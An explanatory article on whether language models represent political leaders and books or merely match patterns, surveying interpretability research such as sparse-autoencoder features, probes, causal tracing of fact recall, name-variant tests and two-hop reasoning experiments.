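# Do language models understand the political leaders and books they are asked about, or only match patterns?

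## The two views and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and many people now use them to look up public figures and books. Someone who types "Describe Angela Merkel" gets a few paragraphs about a physicist who grew up in East Germany, led the Christian Democratic Union and was chancellor from 2005 to 2021. A request to "Summarise *Pride and Prejudice*" produces an account of Elizabeth Bennet, Mr Darcy, the proposal she turns down and the one she accepts. The replies are usually decent, but people disagree about how the model arrives at them.

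According to the pattern-matching view, the model produces its reply from patterns of wording in its training text, where "Angela Merkel" appeared many times near "chancellor", "Germany" and "CDU", or from stored passages from encyclopedias and study guides. On this view, nothing inside the model stands for Merkel or for the novel. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment of 2020 and the "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 made versions of this view famous. According to the representation view, the model forms an internal state that stands for Merkel, linked to her office, party and country, and uses this state to produce the reply. If so, "Merkel", "Germany's first woman chancellor" and her name in Japanese script should all lead to much the same state.

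The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, grant that the pattern-matching view, which they call deflationary, is the simpler hypothesis, since training requires only that a model predict the next word well. They reject it as a general account, but they do not claim that models understand everything they write about. They argue that a single model contains mechanisms ranging from recited fragments to compact general rules, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task. A model might recite a summary of a famous novel but use a quite different mechanism to answer a question about a senator.

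### From a prompt to the next word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the string and runs the model again. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. After training the weights stay fixed, and whatever the model has learned about Merkel is in them. The model computes its activations afresh for each text.

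*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how a small model with 18 layers completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continued with "DAG", which completes the abbreviation NDAG for an organisation that does not exist.

The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to these lists. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, in which each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. In the NDAG prompt, attention carried information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the last position, just after the "N". MLP layers there strengthened activations that favour a D, an A and a G, each in its proper place,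 and these fed an activation that favours the whole token "DAG". Other activations represented that the text was inside an abbreviation and that the N was already there.

At the top, the model converts the numbers at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

This account has gaps. The word "National" had little direct influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered by steering attention, which their method does not explain. They also read the steps off a simplified stand-in for the network. On its own, the largest stand-in chose the same next token as the original model on half of a set of test prompts. For any single prompt, the team adds corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the two models could still produce that output in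 different ways. To check, the team altered individual activations in the original model and found that the effects mostly matched the stand-in's predictions.

Because the name was made up, the whole answer cannot have been in the model's training text. The model put it together from the words in the prompt. But the task was to pick out initials in order, which many people would call pattern matching.

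### What "pattern matching" can mean

Part of the quarrel comes from the phrase itself, which covers several different processes.

The crudest way for a model to produce an answer is to reproduce stored text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, gives a common definition of memorisation, in which the model outputs its training text word for word. A model does this when it recites the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. In the same study, generalisation means using underlying patterns to produce something new. The two are not fully separate, because some of the research the study cites suggests that a model may need to memorise before it can generalise well.

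A model can also rely on surface cues without having a stored answer. It might call a politician conservative because the question mentions Texas, or predict that a glass will break because "glass" and "break" often occur together. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), an experiment on flexible reasoning, collects evidence that models rely on such cues. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, they exploit superficial features of the sentences. Small changes in a prompt's formatting can drastically change their accuracy even when the meaning stays the same.

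Finally, some researchers use "pattern matching" for a process that builds variables inside the model. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define it exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Two fragments of input are functionally equivalent if the learner has seen at least *k* contexts in which one can be swapped for the other, and the swap never changes the answer. For example, if questions about "the author of *Emma*" and "the author of *Persuasion*" always have the same answers in the training text, a learner that has read where the author of *Emma* was born can work out where the author of *Persuasion* was born. The learner's coverage is the set of inputs it can reach through such swaps. Pattern matching in this sense is whatever the learner can do within its coverage, and it needs some other method for inputs outside it.

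Chang and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks with the structure

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ were random tables, so that the models could exploit nothing except substitution. In the example, f₁ would turn "author" and "*Emma*" into Jane Austen, and f₂ would turn Jane Austen and "birthplace" into a village in Hampshire. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training went on. Inside it, the models learned fastest where many contexts supported a swap. The researchers then looked at the activations. Fragments with the same intermediate value had gathered into a tight cluster, well apart from the others, as if the model had a spot for Austen that it reached from either title.

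That is very close to what the representation view requires, although the paper classes it as pattern matching. A person can believe both that models match patterns in this sense and that they represent the people they write about. The pattern-matching view is the stronger claim that stored text and surface cues are all there is. However, when the same variable affected the answer by more than one route, the models did not form a single state for it and used different states in different contexts. So a model may well have an internal state that represents Austen in one kind of question but not in another.

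### Two machines that only match

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine with unlimited storage that only matches patterns. A large team writes down every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user answers with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It could chat sensibly about Merkel for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had come up with every clever reply.

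Block concluded that good answers cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because how it produces them also matters. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If Block is right, researchers have to look inside a model to judge whether it is intelligent, but if the reply is right, careful questioning might be enough.

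The machine would also be too large to build. Block cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block's argument is about the concept of intelligence, so it needs only a machine that is logically possible. But a real language model's weights fit on ordinary computer hardware, so it cannot hold a table of answers to everything. It could still behave like Block's machine on the few thousand most common questions, and people often ask about chancellors and famous novels.

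An n-gram model saves space by counting short runs of words instead of storing whole conversations. *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models* works through a tiny one. Suppose the entire training text is "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three sentences start with "I", so the probability of "I" at the start is 2/3. "Am" follows "I" in two cases out of three, "Sam" follows "am" in one out of two, and a sentence ends after "Sam" in one out of two. The model therefore gives "I am Sam" a probability of

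2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9

"I like ham" is good English, and every word of it is in the training text. But "like" never follows "I" there, so that step has probability zero, and so does the whole sentence. More text only partly solves this. In 9,222 sentences about restaurants, "i want" occurs 827 times, but "i" is never followed by "food", "lunch" or "chinese". Engineers can remove the zeros by giving unseen pairs a small probability by hand, but this adds no information about ham to the model.

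Models that count longer runs of words produce more convincing nonsense. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens with a sentence from a model that counts three-word runs in Jane Austen's writing. The sentence has a man speaking "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Any few words of it sound like Austen, but the model's counts don't record who marries whom.

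Current models are far better than this, but word counts still predict a surprising share of their output. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers with sets of rules built from such counts. The rules agreed with the transformer's top prediction in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia. This agreement doesn't mean that the transformer was counting words, since quite different methods can both put "of" after "the chancellor". But it does mean that fluent, plausible text is weak evidence for the representation view. Cases where word statistics can't predict the answer are more informative.

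### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

If a model does have states that stand for particular things, researchers should be able to find them. Single neurons are a poor place to look, because most of them respond to several unrelated subjects. In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the mid-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one thing. They took the activations *x* from the model's middle layer and trained a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a sum:

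x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed as much as a third of what the model was computing at that layer.

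One of the 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. Photographs of the bridge activated it too, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text. This is hard to explain by surface cues, since a Greek sentence and a photograph share no wording with the English name. Anthropic also listed features for people, such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin, and for cities.

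To measure how specific the feature was, the researchers took about 1,000 of its activations and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each one from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the label fits exactly). The label fit strong activations very well, but weak ones tended to occur on text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by the team's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active, and estimates from a rough reading of the graph that the label suits fewer than 10% of activations. Templeton and colleagues had a partial answer, that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model writes. They also admitted that they had no rigorous way to measure how reliably the feature responds when the bridge comes up.

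The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its highest natural value. When asked about its physical form, the model now answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of explaining that it had none, as it normally did. The public could try the altered model for a short time, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its replies began to focus on the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz use this case to ask when a feature counts as a representation. They require it to respond to the thing it represents in its many forms, to reach its highest values only for that thing, and to help cause correct answers about it. They note that a sceptic can explain away the first two conditions, because any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with the topic. Their argument therefore depends on the causal condition, which they think the amplification experiment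 meets. The experiment does show that the feature can push the model toward the bridge. But it used an extreme setting, ten times the feature's natural maximum, so it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can't choose which features the autoencoder finds, so it may not find one for a particular senator. To study a specific property, a researcher uses a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the property from the activations. To look for party membership, for example, she would run several hundred politicians' names through the language model, record the activations *a* for each, and fit weights *w* so that *w*·*a* is high for one party and low for the other. She would then test the probe on politicians left out of the fitting. If it sorts them correctly, the activations contain information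 about party.

The best-known success comes from the board game Othello. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes how researchers trained a small language model only on written sequences of moves, then used a probe of this sort to recover the state of the board at each move from the model's activations.

But a probe shows only that the information is present. It may detect a by-product that the model never uses, or something correlated with the information, such as a politician's home state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a mapping between internal states and facts in the world does not establish that the model represents those facts. Two models can even have similarly arranged activations while responding to different properties of the input.

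A language model can contain two kinds of information and rely more on one of them when it answers. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 language models and 142 people short scenarios that tested everyday reasoning. In a typical one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The researchers found neurons in the models that tracked a scenario's abstract structure and neurons that tracked its particular content, such as whether the landmark was a city or a painting. A probe could find both kinds of information, but when the researchers disturbed the neurons, the content-sensitive ones proved disproportionately responsible for the models' human-like answers.

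Disturbing the neurons and the Golden Gate experiment are both interventions, in which a researcher deliberately changes activations after predicting the effect. For example, a researcher could replace the state that supposedly represents Merkel with the one for Emmanuel Macron, while keeping the question about Merkel's country the same. The answer should then switch from Germany to France. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using that state to produce the answer.

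### The tests, and what each view predicts

Five tests recur in the experiments on leaders and books. The two views expect different results from each.

| Test | What the researcher does | Pattern-matching view predicts | Representation view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks the same thing in different words, or describes the person without the name | Accuracy drops as the wording moves away from common phrasings | Accuracy holds, because each wording leads to the same internal state |
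| Reversal | Turns a fact around: from "Who wrote this book?" to "What did this author write?" | The model fails unless the training text also had the fact in the reversed order | The model succeeds, if the link between the two states works in both directions |
| Combination | Asks a question that needs two facts which the training text did not state together | The model fails, or guesses from words that often occur together | The model finds the intermediate person or place and continues from it |
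| Transfer | Uses a person or book that was not in the training text and supplies the facts in the prompt | The answer copies phrases from the prompt or falls back on stock material | The model builds a new state from the prompt and answers from it |
| Intervention | Changes the activations that supposedly stand for the person or book | The answer stays the same or falls apart | The answer changes to the one that fits the new state |

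Most of these predictions have a weakness. For example, rewording a question can also lead people to make mistakes. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, human participants averaged 71% overall. On questions about compass directions, they scored 64% when the landmark was something distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was something nearby, such as a painting, though the landmark doesn't affect the correct answer. Two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored higher than the participants overall, at 90% and 87%. Anyone who treats mistakes caused by rewording as proof that a model doesn't understand the subject would have to conclude the same about the participants.

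A model's failure to reverse a fact is also ambiguous evidence. *The Riddle Riddle* cites the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and takes it as a sign of mere association. But a model might have a good internal representation of a person that it can reach only from the person's name. Success at combining two facts proves little if a web page in the training data already stated them together. Stock phrases can also answer many questions about a new novel, because it has much in common with older ones.

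Intervention avoids most of these problems because it tests the internal state directly and makes a prediction that word statistics would not be expected to match. But a result for Merkel's country on one prompt applies only to that prompt. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that models use a mixture of mechanisms, the same model may answer the next question about Merkel by reciting memorized text.

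## Recalling where a political leader was born

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii. A language model given the text "Barack Obama was born in" will usually continue with "Honolulu" or "Hawaii". The prompt contains neither name, so the model has to recall the fact from its weights. The training text probably states this fact many times in nearly the same words, so a correct answer could come from either understanding or pattern matching.

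Researchers have studied completions like this one closely because each fact has just a subject (Obama), a relation (born in) and an attribute (Honolulu). In the usual account, the model combines the tokens of the name at the last one, "Obama", and MLP layers at that position add facts about the person. Attention then carries the requested fact to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

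### Tracing the answer through the model

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method for locating the recall, causal tracing, in a 2022 study of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The researcher runs the prompt three times. In the first run she records the activations and the probability of "Honolulu". In the second she scrambles the numbers that stand for the name, and the probability drops. In the third she scrambles the name again but puts back one recorded state, at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers, the answer depends on something in that state. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, express the effect as a share of what the scrambling destroyed:

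share recovered = (P restored − P scrambled) ÷ (P normal − P scrambled)

If "Honolulu" had a probability of 0.60 in the normal run, 0.10 with the name scrambled, and 0.40 with the name scrambled but one internal state restored, restoring that state would recover 0.30 of the 0.50 lost, or 60%.

Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and found that the MLP layers in the middle of the network were decisive at the last token of the subject. In the Obama prompt, that token is "Obama". The model reads from left to right, so its activations there can depend only on the text up to that point, which doesn't include "was born in". It therefore seems to retrieve information about the person before the prompt indicates which fact is needed, which would be unnecessary if it stored whole sentences.

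In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues studied how information gets from the name to the answer. They blocked attention between the last position in the prompt and selected earlier words, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. According to Saynova and colleagues, blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by about 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "was born in", in the early layers cut it by about 45%. So the relation, here place of birth, seems to reach the end of the prompt before the fact about the person does.

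Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this order by moving states between prompts in four open models of up to 8 billion weights. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. Agarwal replaced the state at the end of the French prompt with the one from the end of the Japanese prompt. In the middle layers, at the depth where this worked best, the models answered "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%. Since "French" is not the right answer to either prompt, the transplanted state must have carried something like "give the language", which the model then applied to France. The swap carried over "Japanese" only in later layers. Across the four models, the relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the country did.

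Agarwal also swapped the states at the subject itself, for example replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan" in a prompt about capitals. After swaps in early and middle layers, the models gave the new subject's answer 90% to 100% of the time. A swap in the very first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so success there proves little. The middle-layer result is what the representation view predicts. But Agarwal's prompts covered capitals, languages, chemical symbols and word forms such as plurals, not politicians.

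The signal for which fact to recall comes only partly from the name. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and move different information. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes on what each head contributed just before the model produced the answer. The best probe identified the correct relation out of five in 91% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes given only what the heads had drawn from the last token of the first-mentioned entity, usually the subject, were correct in 60% to 65% of cases.

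Their results also varied widely between relations. In a harder test with 16 relations, one model's score (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but 40% for "part of". The probes did worse on relations with many possible answers and on those where the same two entities tended to have several connections. Birthplaces have a very large number of possible answers. Popovič and Färber did no interventions, though, and they note that the model may still select the right fact when a probe can't tell the relations apart.

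### From a name to several facts

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, looked more closely at the middle of this process. The team studied one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in a small open model, Pythia 2.8B. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model continues with "basketball". The team used 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. As with politicians, one token of an athlete's name rarely identifies the person. "Adam Smith" and "Adam Driver" share a first name, and the surname "Obama" could belong to Barack or Michelle.

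The model's first two layers combine the tokens of the name at the position of its last token. For athletes with two-token names, the Google DeepMind researchers could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. This sum represents little more than the two separate names, and the sport is hard to read from it. The next five MLP layers convert it into a state from which a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the state's numbers, can read the sport.

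A toy version with one MLP layer shows how such a conversion could work. Suppose the combined name is a list of three numbers, which record whether the tokens "Barack", "Michelle" and "Obama" are present:

Barack Obama = (1, 0, 1)

Michelle Obama = (0, 1, 1)

The layer has two neurons, each of which switches on only when both parts of one name are there:

n₁ = max(0, Barack + Obama − 1)

n₂ = max(0, Michelle + Obama − 1)

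For Barack Obama, n₁ = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and n₂ = max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. Each neuron then adds a fixed list of facts to the state, in the order Honolulu, Chicago, president, Democrat:

output = n₁ × (1, 0, 1, 1) + n₂ × (0, 1, 0, 1)

The output for Barack Obama is (1, 0, 1, 1), so one step has turned the name into a birthplace, an office and a party. The output for Michelle Obama, who was born in Chicago, is (0, 1, 0, 1). If "was born in" follows Barack Obama's name in the prompt, an attention head can keep only the first two numbers, (1, 0), which represent Honolulu. For a question about party, another head would keep the last number.

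Nanda and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that single neurons recognise a full name and output all the person's facts in one step. They found that several layers share the work and build on one another, but they could not attribute it to particular neurons. Their best guess was that these layers amount to a look-up table with no further structure to find, although they could not rule such structure out. They argued that a network applying a general rule usually has intermediate results that a researcher can look for, but no rule leads from the name "Michael Jordan" to basketball, so a network can only memorise the pairing.

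The table's output is much more orderly. The Google DeepMind team replaced everything after layer 16 at the name with a simple linear readout, which they built from the weights of one attention head instead of training it. The readout picked the right sport for 98% of the athletes, and already for about 90% at layer 6. Random guessing among the three sports would be right for a third. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model saw only the name, which means that it retrieves the sport whenever it reads about the athlete, whether or not anyone has asked.

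The 98% figure calls for caution because the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They note that if the model guessed at random for a thousand athletes it had no information about, about 333 guesses would be right. The 50% threshold should have removed many of these lucky guesses, but perhaps not all. The study also covers only one attribute with three possible values, far less than a model might store about a president.

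Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a rival to the look-up table. They trained small one-layer models on invented facts about 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations. In the trained models, a subject's vector was roughly the sum of its attributes:

subject ≈ birthplace + occupation + native language + …

The MLP layer had learned to select whichever attribute was requested in the prompt. To check this, the researchers froze the MLP, invented a new set of facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors. The frozen layer could extract many of the new answers without further training, which a table of the old facts could not have done. The errors also fit this account. When the vectors were too short to hold everything, around 80% of the errors were another attribute of the right subject, similar to answering "lawyer" when asked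 for Obama's birthplace.

Obama's case can't work in quite this way, because the vector for the token "Obama" has to serve the whole family, and a model has to combine the tokens of his name before it has a vector for Barack. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that facts about people became easier to read with a linear probe further into the network. They scored each probe by the rank of the correct answer, with 1 meaning it always came first and 0.5 corresponding to second place. The average score for people rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that both accounts are right about different stages, with something like a lookup filling in the person's state over the early and middle layers and the sum of attributes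 describing the resulting state.

The athletes study partly supports both views. The model memorises the link between the name and the facts, and as far as anyone can tell the link is arbitrary, as one would expect on the pattern-matching view. But the lookup returns a state rather than a piece of text. The model produces this state before it reads the question and can then extract a particular fact from it, which is close to the representation view's description. Memorising the link is also a weak objection to understanding, since people too have to memorise that Obama was born in Honolulu and can't work it out from his name.

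### Other names for the same person

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether different names for a person lead to much the same state, using five models from the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families. They fed in sentences that mention people, places and organisations, recorded the state at the last token of each mention and checked whether mentions of the same entity lay close together. For Joe Biden, the measure works roughly like this:

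purity = Biden mentions in the Biden cluster ÷ all mentions in that cluster

inverse purity = Biden mentions in the Biden cluster ÷ all Biden mentions

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity ÷ (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose a text collection mentions Biden ten times, and the cluster contains eight of those mentions and two mentions of Obama. Precision and recall are then both 0.8, and so is F1.

Some of the names were ambiguous, like "Obama", which could mean Barack or Michelle. The five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on these, averaged over levels of difficulty, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one entity had several different names. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the model distinguished the country of Georgia from the US state. But it had trouble when an entity's names had almost no letters in common. It scored only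 0.5 on the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as Taugrés.

These figures probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. Before measuring the clusters, Sakata and colleagues compressed the states to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find the directions in which entities differ most. The scores, like those from a probe, therefore show only that the states contain the information. Ordinary word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence, did much worse after the same compression, so the labels can't account for the whole result. Context also helped the models. Each one read the full sentence twice, and the researchers took the state from the second reading, when the model had already seen what the sentence was about.

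Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal state at the last token of a name encodes the whole name. They took the state at "tower" in "Eiffel tower", gave it to the model with no other text, and trained a short instruction vector to make the model write out the full name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With random strings of three tokens, the best model reproduced 9%. Names that were common in the training text were easier to recover, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens.

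So models treat a name as a unit and don't simply keep track of the last few words. But the model failed to reproduce about a third of the names in full. When it could also see the original sentence, the best result rose to 93%, and Morand and colleagues conclude that models don't generally store the whole name in its last token. Models can fetch the rest from the text when they need it. The test also covers only the wording of a name, so a model could reproduce "Barack Obama" perfectly without connecting that name to "the 44th president".

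The behavioural evidence is less favourable to the representation view. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a test built from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The test contains 14,672 facts and nearly 16,000 alternative names, including birth names, pseudonyms, abbreviations and common misspellings. For each fact, the question and the correct answer stay the same and only the subject's name changes. The researchers tested 13 models, from small research models to GPT-4o mini.

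Every model gave some answers that were right under one name and wrong under another. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It said the footballer José García Castro played baseball, but got his sport right when the question called him Pepillo II. Small changes of spelling mattered much less, so a question about "Nicolas Sarközy" would probably get the same answer as one about Nicolas Sarkozy. Initials were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family.

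In a preliminary test with an older set of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs of names. That figure understates how much its correct answers depended on the name used, because it was wrong under both names in nearly half the pairs. The published counts imply that, of the 7,106 pairs in which it answered correctly under the usual name, it failed under the alternative name in 2,821, or about 40%.

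Nishida and colleagues nevertheless found a sign that models connect a person's different names. If a model memorised facts separately for each name, its accuracy on "Jack Back" should depend only on how often "Jack Back" appears in the training text. The researchers counted mentions in the training text of ten of the models and found that a person's total mentions under all names also predicted accuracy. For Pythia-12B's answers under alternative names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with the person's total after controlling for the particular name's frequency, and 0.06 with that name's frequency after controlling for the person's total. Both correlations are weak, but the first is hard to explain if the model stores each name's facts separately.

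A model may have a state for Guetta and still answer wrongly about Jack Back because it doesn't connect the pseudonym with him. When the researchers asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, it scored 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The clustering results may look better because Sakata and colleagues gave the models whole sentences, and a sentence about a concert or an election helps to identify an unfamiliar name far more than a short question does. On the present evidence, models have states that several names can lead to, but some names lead there much more reliably than others. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better on pseudonyms.

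### Guessing from the sound of a name

A model can also name the right birthplace without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. The early tracing studies looked only at correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them. Saynova and colleagues went through the 1,209 facts from the 2022 study and judged that the model had probably relied on such a cue for 510. Another check flagged 365 as probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

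To separate the cases, the researchers built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The set for real recall used facts about well-known subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. It kept only correct answers that held up across at least five phrasings and that no obvious cue could explain. The prompts for cue-based answers used invented people, about whom the model can't have learned anything. A model may then rely on the name, as when it makes Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea, or on the phrasing, as when it completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in". Another set collected guesses, which changed when the researchers reworded the question.

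The researchers then repeated the causal tracing. For real recall, the middle MLP layers at the end of the name stood out even more clearly than in the original study. For invented people, no single position was decisive. For plain guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. Blocking attention to the name cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for real recall and about 40% for guesses, but made little difference for invented people. The result for invented people is a little odd, since a guess based on the name should depend on the name. But that set also includes guesses based on the phrasing, so the average is weak evidence about either kind alone.

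A roughly equal mixture of prompts from the three sets again showed a peak at the end of the name, even though two thirds of those prompts showed no such peak on their own. The original finding could therefore have come from only some of the facts in the 2022 study, while the model produced other correct answers in a different way. Saynova and colleagues also trained a small classifier to distinguish real recall, cues, guesses and ordinary text using only the tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

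These results support the three-step account for facts that a model has really learned, but they also show that a correct answer doesn't prove the model used those steps. The sorting was imperfect because the researchers' filters missed some cues, and the results differed between high- and low-probability answers. For GPT-2 XL, the real-recall set contained only 191 different facts.

A model that correctly says where a famous president was born is probably recalling it, because the training text mentions him so often. It may get a little-known provincial minister's country right just by guessing from the surname. Leaders whose birthplaces don't match their names make better test cases. Éamon de Valera, who led Ireland for many years and had a Spanish surname, was born in New York. A model guessing from his surname would say Spain, and one guessing from his career would say Ireland.

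## Answering a question that needs two facts

To name the capital of the state where Ronald Reagan was born, a language model can first recall that he was born in Illinois and then that the capital of Illinois is Springfield. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. Word associations might instead lead the model to "Sacramento", because texts about Reagan often mention California, where he was governor.

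Illinois appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the representation view is right, the model should form an internal representation of Illinois before it answers "Springfield", and changing that representation should change the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Illinois" and read it back, so most of the experiments below make the model answer immediately.

### From Dallas to Austin

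The best-known experiment uses a question about a city instead of a president. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It continued with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had only memorised a similar sentence.

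They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one answer. It relies on a simplified stand-in for Haiku, of the same kind that Ameisen and colleagues used for the made-up abbreviation NDAG. A second network with 30 million features replaced Haiku's MLP layers, while the attention came unchanged from Haiku. Each active feature is a point in the graph, and an arrow between two points shows how strongly one feature affects the other. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers deleted whatever contributed little to the answer. They labelled the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

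The simplified graph for Dallas had these steps:

Dallas → Texas

"capital" → name a capital

Texas + name a capital → Austin

A graph like this describes the stand-in, so the team tested it on Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features at a time, forcing each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features and those that favour "Austin" weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but didn't affect the Texas features. When the researchers directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

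This fits the graph, but some of the agreement comes from the method. The researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer had to respond as the graph predicted. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Suppressing Dallas also can't rule out memorisation, since it would break a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" too.

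Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", which doesn't make Sacramento a likely next word, so the later steps must have used the substituted state. The researchers also substituted places that aren't US states, but had to activate those features more strongly. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt activated.

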